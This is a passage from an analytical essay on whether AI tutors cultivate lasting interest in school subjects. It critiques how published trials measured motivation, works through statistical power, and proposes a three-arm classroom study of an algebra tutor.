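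If felt competence is the problem, motivation may drop later. The Turkish experiment found that students with ready answers tend to overrate what they have learned, so Dana may start the first unaided assignment with confidence and lose it when she gets most of the problems wrong. Waiting will not help her, because each new topic depends on work she copied. She needs to relearn the old material and solve some problems herself. The drop should also be greater after a year of copying than after a month.

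While Dana still has the chatbot, both processes could reinforce themselves. The more she copies, the more tedious unaided work seems and the less of it she can do, which gives her more reason to copy. A tutor that leaves most of the work to the student should do less damage in either case. This is consistent with the programming trial, in which GPT-4 explained errors but left students to correct their own code. Those students showed no significant loss of persistence when the explanations stopped.

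To tell the two apart, researchers could switch off a tutor after a term and ask students how hard the work feels and how capable they feel on the first day without it, a week later and a month later. A comparison group that never had the tutor would answer the same questions. If contrast is the main cause, the two groups' answers should converge within weeks without any extra teaching.

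## Can the measures used show that a tutor cultivates interest?

Even a lasting gain would not be enough to show cultivation. A class might still rate its work highly a month after losing its tutor because the new topic happens to be easy, or because students want to please the researchers. To conclude from the ratings that the tutor cultivated interest in algebra, a researcher has to establish five things:

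- Motivation: the rating or log reflects how motivated students are, and not politeness, habit or confusion.
- Subject: students are motivated to do algebra, and not just to use the tutor.
- Cause: the tutor produced the difference, and students would not have felt the same without it.
- Duration: the difference remains when the tutor is no longer new and no longer available.
- Free choice: students return to algebra when nobody requires it.

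Researchers have done the most to establish cause, because many trials assign the tutor at random, and the least to measure duration and free choice. Strong evidence of cause does not make up for missing evidence on the other two. If Dana's school had assigned its chatbot at random, a trial could show that the chatbot made homework more pleasant, even though Dana still planned to drop mathematics.

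### Four kinds of help with an essay

Using an established scale is one way to be surer that a rating reflects motivation. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) used the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory to compare ChatGPT with three alternatives.

Between July and September 2023, 117 university students came to a laboratory to write an essay in English, their second language. They spent two hours reading about AI and two teaching methods and writing about education in 2035. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups and gave them one hour to revise the essay. One group had no extra help. Another could ask ChatGPT, which had the reading material, the marking criteria and the student's essay, and had instructions to advise rather than write. A third chatted online with an experienced teacher of academic writing. The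 fourth had checking tools that commented on spelling, style, originality and content, partly using GPT-4.

Students answered the inventory's questions on interest and enjoyment, competence, effort and pressure only once, after the task, so there was no baseline. The questions were about "this experimental task". Students also took a test on AI in education before and after the task, and a transfer test on AI in healthcare afterwards to see whether they could apply what they had learned to a new area.

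| Help with revision | Interest/enjoyment (out of 5) | Essay improvement (out of 25) | Knowledge gain (percentage points) | Transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.29 | 1.6 | 20 | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 3.51 | 3.6 | 19 | 78% |
| Human expert | 3.59 | 1.5 | 14 | 77% |
| Checking tools | 3.60 | 1.4 | 16 | 78% |

Interest and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.36), and neither did competence, effort or pressure. Students with ChatGPT improved their essays significantly more than each of the other groups, but they did not gain more knowledge or do better on the transfer test.

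The improvement in the ChatGPT group's essays is less impressive than it looks, because the group had more room to improve. It started with the lowest average score, 13.5, compared with 14.4 to 14.9 in the other groups. After revision, it averaged 17.1, and the group with no help averaged 16.3. Fan and colleagues also noticed some students pasting in ChatGPT's example sentences.

The researchers recorded clicks, page views and keystrokes to see how students worked. During the revision, students with ChatGPT or the human expert read less of the source material than students with no help. Those with ChatGPT tended to go back and forth between the chatbot and their essay, while those with the human expert returned more often to the reading and moved more often between the instructions and checking their work. Fan and colleagues see a danger of "metacognitive laziness" in the ChatGPT pattern,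 meaning that students let the AI plan and check their work for them.

### What the null result excludes

It is tempting to conclude from this experiment that ChatGPT has no effect on intrinsic motivation. The experiment was too small to support that. A standard formula gives the smallest difference between two groups that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level:

Smallest detectable difference (in SD) = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ number of students per group)

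With 117 students in four groups, or about 29 per group, the smallest effect the experiment could detect four times out of five is 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 29), or about 0.74 SD. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to pass it that often. The inventory had answers from 35 students with ChatGPT and 27 with no help, which gives 0.72 SD. The researchers' correction for comparing every pair of groups raises the figure to about 0.9 SD. Kraft counts 0.20 SD as a large effect for an educational programme, and the experiment would usually have missed an effect several times that size.

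Students with ChatGPT rated their interest and enjoyment 0.22 points higher than students with no help, or about 0.34 SD. That is almost the same as the 0.36 SD gain in motivation that Meyer and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 feedback on essays. Their result was statistically significant because they had 459 students. The ChatGPT experiment was smaller, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.85 SD, so its results are compatible with a modest loss of interest, no effect or a large gain. If the true effect were 0.34 SD, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in four.

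The design may also have diluted any effect. Students rated the whole three-hour task, but the kinds of help differed only in the last hour.

Later writers have claimed more than the experiment supports. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) argues that leaving metacognitive work to AI "can also stunt intrinsic motivation", and cites the same reference for this as for metacognitive laziness. The experiment that introduced that term found no significant difference in motivation, and the small difference it did find favoured ChatGPT. Fan and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "may not boost intrinsic motivation", which is a fair summary only if "may" is read as expressing uncertainty. They acknowledge that the sample and the length of the task could explain the lack of differences.

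### Liking a tutor and liking mathematics

A larger version of the same experiment would still have measured motivation for only one essay. Carrigan (2026), in *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, calls it "fundamentally implausible" to capture intrinsic motivation in an experiment built on separate tasks, and wants studies that follow students over time. The first claim is too strong, since a student can find a single task interesting, and the inventory was designed to measure that. But he is right that the rating does not show whether the student will care about the next essay, or about writing in general.

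Interviews about a tutor for mathematical proof illustrate the difference. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, tested the tutor in an introductory discrete mathematics course at an American university. One part highlighted faulty steps in students' proofs. The other was a chatbot that asked guiding questions, though it gave the answer if a student insisted. The researchers randomly split 155 volunteers into two groups of about equal size, giving one access after the first midterm exam and the other after the second. While only the first group had access, its homework grades were higher (99.6% against 96.6%), but its exam results were not significantly different.

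The researchers then interviewed 19 students who had received early access. Twelve said the tutor helped them engage more deeply with the course. One felt more motivated to do homework and put effort into it, and another went back to the lecture notes after getting an answer. The other seven said the tutor had not significantly affected their enthusiasm for mathematics. They mostly saw it as a way to check answers or clear up doubts, and one called its effect on motivation "fairly neutral".

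The two answers are compatible. A student can do more homework because help is available and feel the same about mathematics as before. The two remarks quoted from the 12 more engaged students are about homework and lecture notes, not about liking mathematics more. Elsewhere in the interviews, a student reported feeling "less hopeless and more willing to like start a problem" because the tutor was there to ask. That is a gain in motivation, but it depends on the tutor and might disappear if the tutor were taken away.

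Nineteen interviews cannot show how common these reactions are, and the researchers did not interview students without the tutor for comparison. The only questionnaire on opinions of the tutor measured how easy it was to use. The tutor scored 69.9 out of 100, close to the average of 68 for web applications. Even a much higher score would not show whether students were interested in proofs.

The questions in the Harvard trial also don't separate interest in the subject from engagement with the tutor. After the class, students rated how engaged they felt "while in lecture", and after the home lesson, how engaged they felt "while interacting with the AI tutor". The higher rating for the tutor therefore describes how students felt while using it. None of the four statements that Kestin and colleagues used measured whether students had become more interested in surface tension, fluids or physics.

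Questions about the course itself come closer to measuring interest in a subject. *Artificial intelligence and its influence on student engagement in higher education* (Chen, Dong and Ji, 2026) used such questions with 555 students in introductory courses at four Chinese universities. Each course had two sections with the same instructor. For 12 weeks, one section had EduBot, a tutor with guardrails, and the other had an online forum run by teaching assistants. Students completed a 21-item engagement scale in weeks 1, 7 and 14. The emotional items included "I enjoy learning new things in this course", which students were unlikely to read as a question about EduBot.

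By week 14, ratings of emotional engagement were 0.34 SD higher with EduBot, the smallest of the four effects. The difference was 0.71 SD for behavioural engagement, 0.55 SD for cognitive engagement, and 0.57 SD for "agentic" engagement, which covers asking questions and making suggestions in class. On the seven-point scale, emotional engagement rose from 5.04 to 5.19 in the sections with EduBot and fell from 5.01 to 4.82 in the others, so more than half of the gap came from the decline in the sections without EduBot. Preventing a decline is useful, but the small rise with EduBot suggests that few students became much fonder of the subject over the semester.

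The evidence that EduBot caused the gap is weaker than the published p-values suggest. A coin toss decided which section in each course got EduBot, and four tosses have only 16 possible outcomes. If EduBot did nothing, it would still have had a one-in-16 chance of going to the section with the better semester in all four courses. The p-values are below 0.001 because the statistical analysis showed no sign that sections differ in how their ratings change over a semester, but such differences are hard to judge from eight sections.

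### Faults and merits of self-report

A rating can mislead even when the question asks about the right thing. *Measurement Matters*, by the psychologists Angela Duckworth and David Yeager, reviews ways of measuring personal qualities in schools. According to Education Week (2015), it warns that people may interpret questions differently than researchers intended, that questionnaires may miss small changes, and that people judge themselves by different standards. KUER (2015), a public radio station, adds that if schools are judged by students' answers, teachers may pressure students to give flattering ones. The same could happen if a school's contract for a tutor depended on student ratings.

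The problem of standards may be especially awkward in studies of tutors, because using a tutor may change how students judge their own effort. Suppose two students each spend ten minutes on a hard problem. One is used to a chatbot that explains things within seconds, so ten minutes feels like a long struggle to her. The other has never had such help and thinks ten minutes is normal. If a researcher asks how much effort they put in, the first may give a higher rating for the same work, and the researcher would mistake her changed standard for a change in effort.

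Students in these trials nearly always know whether they have the tutor. Those who have it may give generous ratings because they are grateful, think the researchers hope for good results, or want to keep it. Random assignment does not prevent this, because students still know which group they are in. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to respond favorably but do not remove the wish to please.

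Single questions are instead vulnerable to chance variation, such as a careless click or a bad morning, much of which cancels out when several answers are averaged. A measure's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that reflects real differences between students. If one question has a reliability of 0.5, seven questions of the same quality would have a combined reliability of (7 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.5), or about 0.88. The observed effect in standard deviations is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a true effect of 0.30 SD would appear as about 0.21 SD with one question and 0.28 SD with seven. Chance variation therefore tends to hide an effect rather than create one. Harvard's single statements have a more serious problem, because nobody can check whether students understood "engaged" to mean absorbed, busy or just alert.

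A longer scale may still measure the wrong thing. *Reconsidering the Use of the Mindset Assessment Profile in Educational Contexts* tested, on 992 undergraduates, an eight-item scale meant to measure mindset, or whether people believe that ability can grow. Six of the eight items were more closely related to enjoying thinking and wanting to learn than to mindset. A school that used the scale to evaluate a tutor might report that students' beliefs about ability had changed when the students had only come to enjoy thinking more.

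A missing baseline is less damaging in a randomised trial, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but the estimate is still less precise without one. Chen, Dong and Ji assumed in their planning that students' ratings before and after would correlate at 0.55. With a baseline that correlated this strongly with the final ratings, the smallest difference that Fan and colleagues could reliably detect would have fallen from 0.74 to about 0.62 SD. A baseline also shows whether a gap opened because one group rose or the other fell.

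There is still a strong case for self-report, because interest is partly a feeling and students are best placed to notice their own. *Do Students with Varying Academic Ability Benefit Equally from Personal Qualities?* follows Duckworth and Yeager in arguing that questionnaires may be the best measure of internal states, because people can draw on many observations of their own thoughts and feelings. Questionnaires are also cheap and easy to develop, so researchers can survey thousands of students, or the same students every week.

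Short ratings can be sensitive to change if researchers ask about a particular occasion and repeat the question. Fryer and colleagues used only five statements after each conversation and detected a drop in interest within three weeks. Small changes are easier to miss when a question is about a general quality, such as how curious a student is. A short rating after each lesson is therefore a good way to track rises and falls in interest, but researchers need a measure that changes more slowly to tell whether the interest has become lasting.

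### What clicks and minutes can show

Logs avoid several of these problems. They record how long a student practised without relying on her memory or being swayed by her wish to please the researchers. They also include students who ignore questionnaires. In the trial of the proof tutor, only 41 of the 73 students with early access answered the usability questionnaire, but the software recorded everyone's use. Logging can also continue for months with almost no extra effort.

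Clicks, message counts and time on a page are ambiguous measures of interest. A student who opens the same hint four times may be working hard or may be lost. A student who sends two messages where she used to send six may have lost interest, or she may have learned to ask better questions. A page can also stay open while the student does something else.

Researchers also have to decide how to classify each click, and their choices can create differences between groups. In the essay experiment, students with the checking tools did significantly more "evaluation" than students with no help, while students with ChatGPT did not. However, Fan and colleagues counted opening the checking tools after working on the essay as evaluation. They put conversations with ChatGPT in a separate category, even if the student was asking whether her essay met the marking criteria. The students with the checking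 tools may well have evaluated their work more, but the coding rules alone would produce some difference. The researchers acknowledge that they lacked a mature, targeted measure of metacognitive laziness.

Sometimes a measure is accurate but mislabeled. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, a report on tutors for pharmacy students, describes 300 access sessions with one tutor as the "highest engagement" of any tutor it covers. The number of sessions depends on how many students a course has and how long it lasts, and it does not measure what students felt or how hard they thought.

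In Chen, Dong and Ji's data, students' use of EduBot was only weakly related to how they felt about the course. The number of sessions had a correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of behavioural engagement, but only 0.15 with their ratings of emotional engagement. The second correlation means that differences in use accounted for about 2% of the variation in how students felt. Even that small link may exist because students who already liked the subject used the tutor more.

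Measures of activity can also miss gains in learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers three semesters and 7,200 students, whose instructors designed their own uses of AI. Students learned more, but their recorded activity in the courses and their satisfaction in course evaluations did not change.

Low use is just as ambiguous. Meltzer (2026), in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, writes that the researchers who ran the two trials of an AI reading platform do not know why so many children never opened it. The Tennessee logs also do not show why some students seldom wrote to Khanmigo.

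### How far each trial gets

The table lists what the main trials measured and which of the five points their evidence is relevant to. "Cause" means that random assignment supports a claim about AI's effect on the measured outcome, even if that outcome is not motivation.

| Trial | What the researchers measured | When | Points reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | Four single statements, mostly about the lesson | After each of two lessons | Motivation (for the lesson), cause |
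| Vanzo and colleagues | Ratings of homework; questions about English | Weekly for eight weeks; before and after | Motivation (for homework), cause; no significant effect on the subject |
| Fischer and colleagues | Enjoyment of preparing for a test | Once, after 25 minutes of study | Motivation (for the task), cause |
| Fan and colleagues | Intrinsic Motivation Inventory; study processes | Once, after a three-hour task; during the task | Motivation (for the task); no significant effect |
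| Chen, Judicke and colleagues | Interviews; grades | Once, after use; throughout the course | Motivation and subject, without a comparison group |
| Chen, Dong and Ji | 21-item scale about the course | Weeks 1, 7 and 14 | Motivation, subject; cause only weakly; duration of a few days |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | Grades and activity on course websites | During one semester | Cause (of changes in behaviour) |
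| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | Learning, activity records and course evaluations | Over three semesters | Cause (of learning) |
| Robinson and colleagues | Minutes of use, stories read, reading scores | Over 14 to 31 weeks | Cause, but of the human helper's effect |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Test scores, practice and messages | Over two school years | Cause (of test scores) |
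| Liu, Christian and colleagues | Problems skipped after losing AI help | Within minutes | Cause; duration of a few minutes; partly free choice |
| Nie and colleagues | Optional exam and homework | Within weeks of the chatbot's arrival | Cause, partly free choice |

No trial meets all five points, and the trials with the best evidence on feelings mostly differ from those with the best evidence on behaviour. Chen, Dong and Ji come closest to measuring interest in a subject. They also gave their last questionnaire in the week after EduBot closed, but they say this does not show a sustained effect. Students were still taking the course then, and many may have remembered the tutor warmly.

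Two trials come close to testing free choice, and both results were unfavourable to AI. Students in the free coding course were less likely to take an optional exam if they had been offered a chatbot, and adults who had used GPT-5 skipped more fraction problems after losing it. However, an exam can attract people who want a job as much as people who enjoy coding, and the chatbot was still available. The adults who skipped problems may just have wanted to finish, and unlike the participants in Deci's experiments, they had nothing more attractive to turn to.

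The gap is part of a wider shortage of follow-up. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 88 studies of language-model tutors. In 77 of them, researchers evaluated the quality of the teaching, such as whether the tutor's replies offered useful guidance. Only 34 reported any later outcome for a learner or a task, and evidence on transfer or delayed retention was even scarcer. The review did not count studies of motivation separately, but it mentions one in which students were more engaged with a tutor than with reading and did not learn significantly more in the short term, so engagement cannot be used as a measure of learning either.

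### A study that could show cultivation

A study of whether a tutor cultivates interest would first need to set the smallest effect worth detecting. This could be, for example, a difference of 0.20 SD in interest in algebra six months after students stop using the tutor. Rearranging the earlier formula gives 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.20)², or 392 students per group, if students are randomly assigned individually.

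Assigning whole classes would be better, because students in the same room share tools and notice who has been left out. It also requires more students, because classmates resemble each other. The number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (class size − 1) × ICC, where the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between classes. Chen, Dong and Ji found values from 0.019 to 0.038. With an ICC of 0.04 and classes of 25, the factor is 1.96, which raises the number to about 770 per group. If a fifth of the students don't answer the last questionnaire, the study needs to start with about 960 per group, or 40 classes of 25 in each group.

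The study should divide 120 classes, with 3,000 students in total, into three groups. The first would use a tutor with guardrails during two algebra lessons a week for a school year. The second would spend the same lessons on the same exercises, with prewritten hints and worked solutions but no language model. The third would have ordinary lessons. The main test would compare the first two groups, because both would get extra software, attention and immediate help. Comparing both with ordinary lessons would show whether either program improved on what schools already do.

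Scheduled lessons matter because an optional tutor might reach too few students to produce an average effect of 0.20 SD.

Students would notice that one program holds conversations and the other does not, but they need not know which one the researchers are testing. In *StudentBench* (2026), an experiment that compared AI tutors with human tutors and no tutoring, students with an AI tutor were not told which model they had. Similarly, researchers could give both programs the same name and appearance, and teachers could introduce both as new ways to practise. Students might still wish to please, but this would affect the results for the two programs more evenly.

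Before they start using the tutor, students would answer the seven interest/enjoyment items of the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, reworded to be about algebra. They would answer them again at mid-year, in the last week with the program, and one month and six months after the school switches it off. A pilot should check that students understand the new wording. Students would also answer two shorter sets of questions. The first would cover how much they like the program, so that they can report this separately from their interest in algebra. The second would cover their interest in history, which the tutor should not affect. If ratings of history rose as much as ratings of algebra, the most likely explanation would be good mood or politeness.

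The free-choice test would be a stricter version of the no-credit algebra workshop suggested earlier, again at six months. Students could instead choose a photography workshop, a sports session or going home, and the workshop staff would not know which group a student had been in. Schools would record attendance for all 3,000 students, including those who never filled in a questionnaire. With the ICC of 0.04, the study could detect a rise in algebra attendance from 18% to about 25%. Friends often sign up together, and if that raised the ICC to 0.10, attendance would have to reach about 28% for the study to detect the rise.

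The schools could also record who chooses optional mathematics the following year. This choice has more serious consequences than choosing how to spend a free afternoon, but students make it for many reasons, including career plans and their parents' wishes. This measure should therefore supplement the workshop test rather than replace it.

Two practical problems would remain. The researchers would need to keep the same model and instructions all year, as Chen, Dong and Ji did for their semester, even as better models appeared. Students could also still use ChatGPT on their phones with the school's tutor switched off. The follow-up questionnaires should ask about other chatbots, but the results would have to include everyone, because if they compared only students who stayed away from AI, the groups would no longer be formed by lottery alone.

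Researchers should decide how they will interpret the results before collecting data. If students who had the tutor rated algebra higher six months later than those who had the prewritten hints, and more of them came to the algebra workshop, that would be good evidence that the tutor cultivated interest. If the ratings differed in June but no longer did by December, the tutor had held situational interest for a while. If students loved the tutor but felt no differently about algebra, it had made their homework more pleasant without making them more interested in the subject. And if both programs beat ordinary lessons by the same amount, schools could cultivate interest with good exercises and prompt hints, without a language model.
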